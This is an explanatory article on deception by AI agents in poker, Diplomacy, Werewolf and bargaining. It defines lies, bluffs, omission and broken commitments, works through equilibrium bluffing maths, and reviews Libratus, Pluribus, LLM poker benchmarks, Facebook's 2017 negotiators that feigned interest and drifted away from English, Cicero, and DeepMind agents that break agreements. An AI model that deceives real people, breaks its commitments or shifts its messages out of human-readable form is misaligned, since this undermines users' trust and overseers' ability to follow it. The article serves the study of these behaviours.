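# Deception by AI agents in negotiation, Diplomacy and social deduction games

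## The games, and what counts as deception in them

AI agents that play poker, Diplomacy or Werewolf sometimes win by getting other players to believe things that are not true. Poker programs do this through their bets. Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta presented in 2022, negotiated with human players in written English. Since 2023, researchers have also had general language models, the kind behind chatbots, play social deduction games, in which a hidden minority tries to avoid being identified by the rest. Games suit this research because they have fixed rules, a winner and a full record of what players said and then did. But people who have read the same transcripts disagree about what to call deception and whether the machine deceived anyone.

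### The rules

Heads-up poker is poker between two players. In Texas hold'em, the most common version, each player gets two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. A player who faces a bet can match it, raise it or fold, giving up the hand and whatever is already in the pot. If both players stay to the end, the better five-card hand wins. If one folds, the other takes the pot without showing any cards, so a player with a poor hand can win by betting as though it were a good one.

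In Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They fight over 34 provinces called supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Before each turn the players talk, mostly in private. They then write secret orders for their armies and fleets and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an army cannot push another out of a province without support from a second unit, which may well belong to another player. Players therefore need to negotiate, and *Introduction to Diplomacy* describes the essence of good play as being on the larger side when two powers attack one. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), players may say anything they wish and no agreement binds them. In one of its examples of a blocked move, Russia promises Germany to leave Prussia but then stays there. The same publisher's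 *Quick Start Rules* (2023) warn that players who lie all the time run out of allies. The game with free conversation is called full-press Diplomacy, and the version without any is called no-press Diplomacy.

Werewolf, also called Mafia, originated at Moscow State University in the late 1980s. A few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The rest are villagers, who know only how many wolves there are. At night the villagers close their eyes while the wolves silently pick one of them to kill. By day the survivors argue about who the wolves are and vote to eliminate someone. The villagers win when no wolves remain, and the wolves win when there are as many wolves as villagers. Most versions add a seer, a villager who learns each night whether one chosen player is a wolf, and any player may falsely claim to be the seer. In 2006 Braverman, Etesami and Mossel proved that without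 a seer, and with perfect players, the villagers can do no better than vote at random. Live groups of villagers usually win more often than such mathematical models predict, partly because real wolves reveal themselves by how they talk and vote.

### What kind of contest each game is

Heads-up poker is a zero-sum game, so whatever one player wins, the other loses. Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. Two neighbours can both gain from an alliance even though each hopes to win alone. Werewolf is zero-sum between the two teams, but the villagers need to cooperate without knowing who the other villagers are.

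A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, nobody can beat an equilibrium strategy on average. Programs often look for one through self-play, or training against copies of themselves. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), the paper that introduced Cicero, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that some self-play methods are certain to find an unbeatable strategy in finite two-player zero-sum games, given enough computing power. This guarantee doesn't hold in games that involve cooperation with people, because the copies may settle on habits that human partners find baffling. Even in no-press Diplomacy, a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly among several humans.

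The two kinds of contest also call for different kinds of deception. Bakhtin and colleagues note that communication has no value in purely adversarial games such as chess and poker. A poker player has no good reason to believe what an opponent says about the cards, so players have to mislead each other through their bets. In Diplomacy, players often have good reason to believe an ally's messages, which makes lying in them useful.

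Researchers often compare players by Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. On the usual scale, a player rated 200 points higher should win about 76% of games, counting a draw as half a win.

### Lies, bluffs and broken promises

In a sense broad enough to cover all three games, deception means causing false beliefs in others as a means to some end. An agent can do this with true statements, or without saying anything. The survey *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) includes the case of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game *StarCraft II*, which sent forces to one area to distract from its real plans.

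A lie is defined more narrowly, as a statement that the speaker has reason to think is false and intends to be believed. "Has reason to think" is a looser test than the one most philosophers use. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition, which requires that the speaker believe the statement is false and intend the person addressed to believe it is true. The looser test suits machines better because researchers can often check what information a program had, or which move it was planning, when it sent a message.

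A person can lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive without lying. A lie deceives no one if nobody believes it, and it can even turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, a prisoner sends his guards to a cemetery to keep them away from a comrade, who happens to be hiding there. A true statement can also be used to deceive, which philosophers call a palter. For example, a woman who is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week answers that he has been ill for a fortnight, which is true, although she had a date with him last night.

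A bluff is an action or claim that presents a player's position as stronger than it is. Betting with a weak hand is a bluff but not a lie, because the player asserts nothing. Equivocation is vague or evasive speech that misleads without a plain falsehood, such as "let's see how the spring goes" from a neighbour who has already decided to attack.

Omission means withholding information. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes Ellin as counting it as deception when the uninformed person is misled into a false conclusion. That condition is needed because some philosophers object that leaving people ignorant does not deceive them, since a person who has never heard of a plan holds no false belief about it. Omission in negotiation often meets the condition, because people usually take an ally's silence to mean that nothing has changed. *Should I Trust You?*, a 2025 study of deception in Diplomacy,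 lists omission beside outright lies as a way for one player to get another to accept a bad agreement.

The last kind is the broken commitment, in which a player promises an action and then does not carry it out, whatever the reason. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) count these automatically. Their software extracts the promised move from a message and scores 1 if that move is missing from the player's final orders, and 0 otherwise. They settled for this measure because measuring deception itself would require estimating what the listener believed before and after the message, which nobody has recorded.

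### One message under several definitions

Suppose a game of Diplomacy is on its first turn. France has armies in Paris and Marseilles, Germany has one in Munich, and all three could move into Burgundy, the province between them. Germany proposes in a message that both sides leave Burgundy empty. France replies, "My army in Paris is going to Picardy." Germany takes this as agreement and sends the Munich army north to the Ruhr. When the players reveal their orders, a French army is in Burgundy, next to undefended Munich.

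Whether France lied, broke a commitment or deceived Germany depends on facts the board does not show. The table gives the verdict for that turn and some variations on it. The last column uses the traditional definition of deception, which requires the deceiver to intentionally cause a belief that they know or think is false.

| What happened | Lie | Broken commitment | Deception, if it requires intent |
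|---|---|---|---|
| France planned to move Paris to Burgundy all along | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same, but Germany did not believe the message and moved to Burgundy too, so that neither army got in | Yes | Yes | No, only an attempt |
| France meant Picardy, changed plans after talking to Italy, and kept quiet | No | Yes | Disputed |
| France meant Picardy and wrote the wrong order by mistake | No | Yes | No |
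| France moved Paris to Picardy, as stated, and Marseilles to Burgundy, hoping Germany would not think of Marseilles | No | No | Yes |

A slip of the pen is possible because the official rules hold players to any legal order, even one written by mistake. The change of plan is harder to classify. France's message was sincere when sent, but France later knew that Germany was relying on something no longer true and didn't correct it. Anyone who accepts deception by omission will probably call this deception. Wongkamjan and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Germany agrees to go to Sweden but goes to Denmark instead, to defend against France, without telling England. They count this as deception, even though Germany may not have intended to deceive, because Germany altered England's belief and England might have acted on it.

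The Marseilles trick creates the opposite problem. It leaves Germany as badly off as the plain lie does, but a count of broken commitments leaves it out. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention top players who deceive on purpose without saying anything untrue. Such a count can therefore overstate deception by including mistakes and honest changes of plan, or understate it by omitting tricks like this one. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, especially when comparing humans with a program, because they may differ in how often they change plans or choose their words carefully.

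A false promise in Diplomacy can be a lie, even though everyone has agreed to a game in which promises do not bind. Some philosophers' views suggest otherwise. Hugo Grotius held that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly consented to hear untruths. Thomas Carson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, imagines two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their final price and expect the same from each other. On his account, neither is vouching for the truth of the figure, so neither is lying. That may be right about prices, but it fits Diplomacy badly because Diplomacy players do rely on each other's promises. They move armies away from borders because of them, and could not form alliances otherwise. The agreement at the start of the game makes a false promise fair play, but the player who makes it still intends it to be believed.

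### Whether a machine has to mean it

The usual reason for including intent in the definition of deception is that the definition would otherwise be too broad. A white wall that looks red under a red lamp would count as deceiving people, and so would a speaker who passes on an honest mistake about the date of a talk. Peskov and colleagues also included intent in their 2020 study of lies in human Diplomacy games. They told players, as quoted by Wongkamjan and colleagues, that someone who lies says what they know to be false "in an attempt to deceive the listener." This works well with people, who generally know what they intended and can report it.

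*The Intent to Deceive*, a much-cited 1977 paper by the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, defines deception broadly enough to include causing or merely allowing a false belief, even unintentionally. Its definition of lying is much narrower. Liars must disbelieve what they assert and must think the hearer is justified in taking it as sincere.

Park and colleagues define deception by AI systems without requiring literal beliefs or goals. A system deceives when it systematically gives people false beliefs that serve some end other than telling the truth. They chose this definition because it is controversial whether AI systems have beliefs and desires, and false beliefs cause harm whether or not that question is settled. Their test is whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. They think there are good arguments that some current systems have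 beliefs and goals, on the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, but they want a definition that holds even if those arguments fail. For instance, a language model that is only playing a role can still play a deceptive one.

The word "systematic" separates deception from accident, so one French army in Burgundy is not enough to show deception. A program would count as deceptive if its neighbours regularly ended up with false beliefs and those beliefs regularly helped it win, even if every message matched its plan when it was sent. Under a definition based on intent, the same program might not count as deceptive at all. Cicero has prompted a similar disagreement. Park and colleagues call it deceptive, while one of its developers described it as never intentionally backstabbing anyone.

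The behavioural definition is useful for deciding whether to rely on a program's promises, because it concerns how often those promises fail and who gains when they do. The other definition is better for judging whether a training method produced sincere messages, which requires comparing each message with the plan behind it. Applying the behavioural definition takes many games, because a few damning transcripts alone cannot establish a pattern.

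### Three meanings of "reading an opponent"

People say that a good player of these games can read an opponent, and the phrase covers three different abilities.

One skill in these games is inferring hidden facts from actions, which doesn't require understanding anything the players say. A poker player sees a large bet and works out which hands would explain it. A villager notices from three days of votes that one player has never voted against a wolf.

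Another is inferring beliefs and plans from words. Bakhtin and colleagues, who built Cicero to do this, describe it as inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations. In practice, it predicted each player's moves from the board and the dialogue so far. Opponent modelling is predicting what a particular player will do from that player's past actions or words. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. A program can model opponents without much theory of mind. For example, it may predict that Germany will leave Munich based only on how earlier players behaved after similar messages.

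The last ability is inferring emotions, such as fear in a voice or anger that seems put on. Human players value it highly. In 1998 an Interior Ministry college in Kaliningrad published a textbook that used Mafia to teach the reading of body language, and one common explanation for villagers' success in live games is that feigned outrage is hard to keep up. A program that sees only bets has no faces or voices to work from, and one that sees only typed messages has only their wording and timing. It might still pick up some emotion from those, but winning is weak evidence that it does, because the other two abilities can be enough to win.

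## How poker programs learned to bluff, from 1950 to 2026

Poker programs can bluff well without knowing anything about their opponents. The sizes of the bet and the pot determine how often a program should bluff, and it can work this out by playing against itself.

### The arithmetic of a bluff

Suppose Ann and Bob have reached the last round of betting with P chips in the pot. Ann holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. Bob holds something in between and doesn't know which kind Ann has. Ann can bet B chips, and Bob must then call (match the bet) or fold.

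If Bob calls, he wins P + B when Ann is bluffing and loses B when she isn't. Write b for the share of Ann's bets that are bluffs. Compared with folding, calling gains Bob on average

b(P + B) − (1 − b)B.

If this is positive, Bob should always call, and Ann's bluffs lose money. If it is negative, Bob should always fold, and Ann's strong hands win only what was already in the pot. Ann does best by making it zero, so that Bob gains nothing from either choice:

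b = B / (P + 2B).

Bob has a similar problem. A bluff wins P for Ann if he folds and costs her B if he calls. If he calls with probability c, a bluff earns her (1 − c)P − cB on average, which is zero when

c = P / (P + B).

If Bob calls less often than this, Ann can profit by betting every worthless hand. If he calls more often, she can stop bluffing and collect from him with her strong hands.

With 100 chips in the pot and a bet of 100, one third of Ann's bets should be bluffs, and Bob should call half the time. With a bet of 1,000, about 48% should be bluffs, and Bob should call 9% of the time.

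At these rates Ann's bluffs only break even, but they still raise her winnings because they make Bob call sometimes, and some of those calls are against her strong hands. If Ann never bluffed, Bob would always fold, and each strong hand would win her 100 chips. With the right number of bluffs, a strong hand wins 150 on average when she bets 100, and about 191 when she bets 1,000. So a huge bet can be better than a moderate one, as long as Ann's strong hands are unbeatable. If Bob might hold a better hand, he can call with it and win her 1,000.

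### Kuhn's three-card game

In 1950 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn published the solution to a poker game small enough to check by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and take one card. The first player can check (pass) or bet one chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can end the hand by checking too, or can bet one chip. If the second player bets, the first player calls or folds. The higher card wins.

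In equilibrium, the second player does the following:

- With the king, always bet or call.
- With the queen, never bet, but call a bet one third of the time.
- With the jack, always fold to a bet, but after a check, bluff one third of the time.

The first player has many equally good strategies, one for each number a from 0 to 1/3. The first player bets the jack with probability a and the king with probability 3a, and always checks the queen. If the second player bets after a check, the first player folds the jack, calls with the king, and calls with the queen with probability a + 1/3. For every value of a, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand.

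These numbers fit the formulas for Ann and Bob. The pot holds two chips and the bet is one, so a quarter of bets should be bluffs. The second player bets every king and a third of the jacks, which makes one bluff for every three real bets. The first player can set a to 0 and never open with a bluff, but the second player needs to bluff. If the second player never bluffed with the jack and changed nothing else, the first player could safely fold the queen to any bet, and would go from losing 1/18 of a chip per hand to winning 1/18.

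### How a program finds the right frequencies

Two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets has a game tree of more than 10^164 positions, so nobody can solve it with a few equations. Programs approximate an equilibrium instead, usually with a method from 2007 called counterfactual regret minimisation. According to Brown and Sandholm (2019) in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, every competitive Texas hold'em program of the previous six years or more had used some version of it. The method works like this:

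1. The program starts with a random strategy for every player and plays out a hand against itself.
2. At each decision, it calculates what every available action would have earned. It can do this because it knows the strategies on all sides.
3. From each of those figures it subtracts what its current strategy earns on average at that point. It adds the difference to a running total for the action, called the action's regret.
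4. It then updates its strategy and plays again, millions of times over.

The usual rule for the update is regret matching. The program ignores actions with negative regret and chooses each of the others in proportion to its regret:

probability of an action = its positive regret / the sum of all positive regrets.

If no action has positive regret, it chooses at random.

When the second player in Kuhn's game holds the jack and the first player has checked, checking loses one chip for certain. A bluff wins one chip if the first player folds and loses two if the first player calls. At the start both sides act at random, so the bluff earns −0.5 on average, the check earns −1, and an even mix of the two earns −0.75. The bluff's regret is therefore +0.25 and the check's is −0.25. Only the bluff has positive regret, so in the next round the program always bluffs.

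Suppose that by then the first player has started calling 80% of the time. The bluff now earns −1.4 and the check still earns −1. The current strategy is to bluff every time, so it earns −1.4 as well. The bluff's regret stays at 0.25, and the check's rises by 0.4 to 0.15. The program will now bluff with probability 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%. (The full method also weights each regret by how likely the cards and the opponent's play are to lead to that decision.)

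The strategy keeps swinging back and forth like this, but in two-player zero-sum games its average over all the rounds is certain to approach an equilibrium, which for the jack means bluffing one third of the time. The procedure has no rule about bluffing, and the program needs no records of human play. It bets weak hands because doing so earned more against earlier versions of itself.

### Libratus and the oversized bet

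In January 2017 Libratus, a program that Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Over 120,000 hands it won 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand, and players use it to compare results at different stakes. Strong professionals win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

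Libratus computed a strategy for a simplified version of poker in advance, using counterfactual regret minimisation. From the third of the four betting rounds, and sometimes earlier, it calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand. Libratus used no neural networks, although *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as based on one. DeepStack, a rival program of the same period, did use them.

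Libratus's most striking habit was betting far more than the pot. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, Brown recalls that with 100 dollars in the pot, people usually bet between 25 and 100, or perhaps 150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around 10,000. A professional holding the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes trying to decide whether it was a bluff. Good players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players, who went all in for no reason. As Ann's sums show, these bets can work because a very large bet gets the most out of an unbeatable hand, as long as nearly half of such bets are bluffs. Brown says that they have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

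At the end of each day, the researchers also gave the professionals a log of every hand Libratus had held. Normally a player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. The professionals studied the logs and still lost. Libratus's bluffs didn't depend on secrecy, because an equilibrium strategy still works when the opponent knows it. Ann could tell Bob that exactly a third of her bets are bluffs, and he would still have no better reply.

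### Pluribus against six-player tables

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm presented in 2019, plays six-player no-limit hold'em. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who uses it. There may be many equilibria, and if each player picks a different one, their combined strategies may not form an equilibrium. Brown and Sandholm therefore set the practical goal of consistently beating strong human players.

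Pluribus first computed a rough strategy for the whole game, which its developers call the blueprint. This took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. To keep the game manageable, the program considered between one and 14 bet sizes at each decision and treated similar hands, such as nine-high and ten-high straights, as identical.

Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first betting round, then searches for a better strategy during play. Chess programs search by looking a few moves ahead and estimating how good each resulting position is, but that fails when players have hidden information. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses at random, always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy until the opponent notices and switches to paper. Pluribus guards against this by assuming that, beyond the point where its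 search stops, each player can choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint, or a version of it that leans towards folding, calling or raising. A lopsided strategy will do badly against at least one of them.

Pluribus also plans for hands it doesn't have. Before acting, it calculates how likely it would have been to reach this point with each possible pair of cards, and how it would play each pair. Then it looks up the action for the cards it holds. If it bet only with the best possible hand, its opponents could fold whenever it bet. Planning for all the hands together keeps strong hands and bluffs in the right proportion, as in Ann's case, but across hundreds of possible hands.

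In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won at least $1 million at poker. The professionals shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. The standard error was 2.5, so the 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to nearly 10. The developers counted the result as significant (p = 0.028) because they used a one-sided test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than the professionals.

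In another test, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The program won 3.2 big blinds per 100 hands overall (standard error 1.5). Together, the two tests are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than the professionals, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

Pluribus played a fixed strategy. It had no information about who its opponents were and did not adapt to their habits. In the main test, however, every player kept the same alias, so the professionals could track each other's play and the program's. Elias and Ferguson played from home, and Brown and Sandholm told them that Pluribus would not react to how long they took to decide. Pluribus could not see or hear its opponents, so its bluffs did not depend on reading their emotions.

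### Why exploiting an opponent is risky

An equilibrium strategy gives up some of the winnings a player could get by exploiting an opponent's weaknesses, in exchange for safety. Suppose again that the pot and the bet are both 100 chips, and that Ann has unbeatable and worthless hands equally often. In equilibrium she bets all the unbeatable hands and half the worthless ones, and wins 75 chips per hand on average.

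Suppose Bob is too cautious and calls 40% of the time instead of 50%. Ann's equilibrium strategy still wins an average of 75 chips per hand, but she can raise that to 80 by betting every worthless hand, since each bluff now earns 20 chips on average. Half of her bets are then bluffs. If Bob notices and starts calling every time, her average drops to 50, which is 25 less than her equilibrium strategy would win.

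The risk may still be worth taking if Bob is slow to notice, and a strong human player might well take it. Brown and Sandholm decided against it for Pluribus. They note that, except in certain restricted cases, a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit someone becomes exploitable too. The methods available at the time also needed far more hands than a person does to learn an opponent's habits.

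### Whether an equilibrium bluff is deception

Park and colleagues list Pluribus's bluffs among their examples of AI deception. But deception requires someone to hold a false belief, and it is not clear that any player at the table does.

If Bob understands the game, he knows that a third of Ann's bets are bluffs, so when she bets, he correctly thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she has nothing. He may fold, but not because of a false belief. Over many hands, his beliefs are as accurate as the available information allows. On this view, Ann is hiding her cards rather than deceiving Bob about them.

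A bluff misleads Bob in a single hand, which is one argument for calling it deception. Before Ann bet, he thought there was a 50% chance that her hand was strong. Now he thinks the chance is 67%, when in fact she has nothing. The bet moved him away from the truth, and she profits if he folds. But her bets with strong hands raise his estimate by the same amount, towards the truth, and she couldn't have one effect without the other. If deception has to be systematic, as it does in Park and colleagues' own definition, this looks more like noise than deception.

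Real opponents are often less well informed than Bob. Someone who thinks that very large bets always mean strong hands will form a false belief when Libratus bluffs, and lose money as a result. That fits the behavioural definition of deception quite well. But the bet did not depend on this mistake, and Libratus would have made it even against someone who understood its strategy perfectly. So the same bluff can deceive one opponent and only leave another uncertain. A false promise in Diplomacy is a clearer case of deception, because it works only if the other player believes it.

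### Language models at the poker table

General language models have been trained on a great deal of text about poker, but most have had no special training in playing it. In March 2026 Provost and colleagues, who work for the poker-training company GTO Wizard, tested 14 of them against the company's program. "GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal", poker players' term for equilibrium play. Each model played 5,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em, using a text description of the hand so far and no outside tools. In May, *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reported later results against the same opponent. The table gives a selection of results, corrected for luck. Gaps of a few big blinds are within the margin of error.

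| Player | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert rules | −5.7 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert rules | −8.0 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 alone | −13.2 | Li and colleagues |
| Expert rules without a language model | −13.2 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 alone | −16.0 | Provost and colleagues |
| Slumbot, a 2018 champion program | −19.4 | Provost and colleagues |
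| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −20.4 | Provost and colleagues |
| Grok 4 alone | −60.0 | Provost and colleagues |
| Folding every hand | −64.6 | Provost and colleagues |
| GPT-4 alone | −136.2 | Provost and colleagues |

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Some of their remaining losses come from misreading. GPT-5.3 got the suits of its own cards wrong in about 2% of hands. Other losses come from poor balance. Provost and colleagues found that the models mostly play the hand they hold, without accounting for the other hands an opponent might think they have. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could tell that a second raise meant a very strong hand. Pluribus avoids this mistake by planning at once for every hand it could hold.

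The benchmark also understates how much GPT-5.3 could lose by making that mistake. GTO Wizard's program plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, so it gains when the opponent makes a bad play, but not when the opponent makes a sound play too often or too rarely. Likewise, Ann's equilibrium strategy wins no more from Bob when he calls too rarely. An opponent who studied GPT-5.3's habits could probably win more than 16 big blinds per 100 hands.

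Human experts wrote PokerSkill's library of rules, which covers about 60 betting situations and 23 classes of hand. A conventional program identifies the situation, shows the model only the relevant rules and limits it to a few reasonable actions. PokerSkill cut GPT-5.5's losses by more than half. The rules without a model did no better than GPT-5.5 without the rules, so the model must have contributed some judgement of its own. Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is knowing which of many familiar principles should decide a particular hand.

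*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, examined the models' written reasoning as well as their results. Eight older models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, played conventional programs at limit hold'em and at Leduc hold'em, a much smaller game. Each pairing played 50 deals twice, with the positions swapped. Every model lost to the programs based on regret minimisation, although some beat weaker programs. With only 100 games per pairing, GPT-4o's loss of 8 chips to the Leduc program could easily be luck.

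The models repeatedly relied on rules of thumb instead of calculating, got facts wrong, and acted against their own reasoning. GPT-4o, for example, classed a king and a ten as a weak hand to fold, though the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. A small Qwen model correctly explained that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised. After training on about 5,000 expert examples and then reinforcement learning, another small Qwen model gave explanations that sounded more professional, but it still lost to the regret-based program. When Dai and colleagues instead trained the model to consult a poker solver, it came close to breaking even.

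Models have also played one another, and the largest such test is on Game Arena, a platform run by Google's Kaggle. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 900,000 hands among ten models, with every deal played twice so that each side had the same cards. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, followed by o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9. GPT-5.2 had also led Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, a test at ten-player tables, in December 2025.

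Such winnings depend heavily on who else is playing. Grok 4 finished third on Game Arena, but against GTO Wizard's program it did about as badly as if it had folded every hand. The two tests used different stack sizes and instructions, but the difference in opponents probably matters more. Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine Game Arena pairings, and Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute its high total to large wins in favourable pairings. Skill at poker is also a poor guide to skill at games with conversation. Gemini 3 Pro lost money at poker on Game Arena but was among the top two models at Werewolf there.

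Game Arena was designed to reward adaptation. Models played in runs of 100 hands, could read the full history of the run, and saw both players' cards after every hand. Their instructions were to play close to equilibrium and depart from it only to exploit an opponent. The leaderboard doesn't separate these two skills, so a high score might reflect good reading of opponents or only solid basic play.

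*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tried to measure bluffing directly. Seven models played 1,000 hands at one table, in 50 short tournaments. Claude Opus 4.6 won the most chips, 15,730, and Grok 4 was second with 3,705. The four models behind them were too close to rank. The researchers counted a bet or raise after the first betting round as a bluff if the player had less than a 35% chance of winning. They scored each model on how often its bluffs worked, how well the bluffs suited the shared cards, and whether its written reasoning showed that it knew its hand was weak, as judged by another language model.

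Grok 4 got the highest bluffing score, but it bluffed only six times, and four of those bluffs worked. Singla and colleagues say a score needs at least 20 bluffs to be reliable. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was from the same model family as one of the players, GPT-5.4, although they say it came from a different family than the players. Grok's six bluffs made up about 5.5% of its bets and raises after the first round, while the formula for Ann gives 25% for a final bet of half the pot. The comparison is rough, since Grok's figure includes earlier rounds and comes from a table of seven, but it suggests that even the top-scoring model bluffed too little.

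In all six cases, the judge decided that Grok knew its hand was weak. Libratus and Pluribus could not provide this kind of evidence about intent, because they produced only probabilities and bets. The evidence calls for some caution, though, because Dai and colleagues found models whose actions contradicted their stated reasoning.

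## Early bargaining programs and broken agreements, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained programs to bargain in written English, and some of the programs came to mislead their partners without being designed to. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind studied what happens when Diplomacy programs are free to break their agreements. That same year, Meta (formerly Facebook) built a Diplomacy program that could not send messages. An expert player recalls that it gained his trust through its moves and then attacked him.

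### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divide five to seven items, each a book, hat or ball. Each player has a private value for each type of item, and the whole collection is worth 10 points to each player. They exchange messages, and then each separately enters the split they think they have agreed on. If the entries differ or there is no deal, both get nothing. An item that is worthless to one player always has some value to the other.

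A neural network learned to imitate people by predicting, word by word, 5,808 negotiations between paid online workers. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then tried two ways of making it bargain for points. One was reinforcement learning, in which the program negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation network. After each conversation, training made the words the program had used more likely if it had scored above its running average, and less likely if it had scored below.

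The other was to look ahead by simulating dialogue. Before sending a message, the program drafts 10 candidates. For each one, it simulates the rest of the conversation five times, writing both sides' messages, and averages the points it would win. It then sends the candidate with the highest average.

Lewis and colleagues give an example in which a program that used both methods negotiated with a person over these items:

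| Item | Number | Value of each to the program | Value of each to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The program first offered the ball in exchange for everything else, and the human refused. The program then asked for only the hats, and the human accepted. The program got all 10 of its points, and the human got 6.

Asking for the books gave the program something to concede. Dropping the request raised the human's share from 2 points to 6 without losing the program any points. If it had asked only for the hats at the start, it could have conceded only by giving up a hat, which would have lost it 5 points.

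Look-ahead can find this tactic without an explicit model of what the partner believes. Suppose that in the simulations, partners who hear the modest request accept it half the time and otherwise hold out for a hat, so that opening earns 7.5 points on average. Suppose also that partners who hear the greedy request first are relieved by the later concession, and only one in five holds out for a hat. The greedy opening then earns 9 points on average, so the program starts with the greedy request.

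The program may have deceived the human, but neither of its messages was false. It made an offer and then wrote that it needed the hats, which were the only items worth anything to it. The human came closer to lying, by refusing the first offer on the grounds that the ball "is not going to give me anything" when it was worth 2 points.

Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest but give no rate, so readers can't tell whether the programs did this more often than people do. A program that always opened by asking for nearly everything would also produce this transcript, however much it valued the books. Facebook announced that the bot had discovered the tactic and that the researchers had not programmed it. That is true but incomplete, because the program drew its candidate messages from a network that had learned to write by imitating human bargainers. Look-ahead could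 only select a greedy opening that the network could already write.

The tougher programs did worse against people than against the imitation network. The table shows average scores against people, counting a failed negotiation as zero.

| Program | Program's score | Human's score | Negotiations ending in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
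| With look-ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The program with both methods outscored its human partners but won no more points than the one that only imitated people. Many people preferred to get nothing rather than give in to a partner who kept repeating the same demand. The simulated partners rarely did this, so the program could not learn to expect it. It also annoyed people by starting messages with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suspect that it had picked up a pattern from the human dialogues, where people seldom kept bargaining after such words.

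### Why the programs stopped using English

The practice partner had to stay fixed because when both programs learned at once, their messages drifted away from English. The points depended only on the final split, so the reward didn't require words to keep their ordinary meanings as long as the programs responded usefully to each other's messages. One message from a pair of programs called Bob and Alice began "Balls have zero to me to me to me".

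Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared this to the shorthand that groups of people invent. Dazed quoted his example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Press reports spread the story that Facebook had shut down the program because it was becoming too clever. WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017) corrected this and reported Batra's explanation that the researchers had not included a reward for writing as a person would. For the published experiments, the researchers froze the partner and mixed further training on the human dialogues into the reinforcement learning.

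### Diplomacy agents that break agreements

In the bargaining task a deal was final once both players had entered it, so nobody could break one. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied broken promises in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*. They took DeepMind programs that already played no-press Diplomacy and added a way for them to agree on the next turn's moves by exchanging formal proposals rather than sentences.

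In one version, two agents could agree only to peace, meaning that neither would attack the other's units or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. Each agent simulated the next turn with and without peace, and proposed peace if that improved its own chance of winning. Peace took effect if both proposed it.

In the other version, an agent could propose a complete set of orders for itself and a partner. To find a proposal that the partner might accept, it looked for a high value of

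(A's chance of winning with the deal − A's chance without it) × (B's chance with the deal − B's chance without it).

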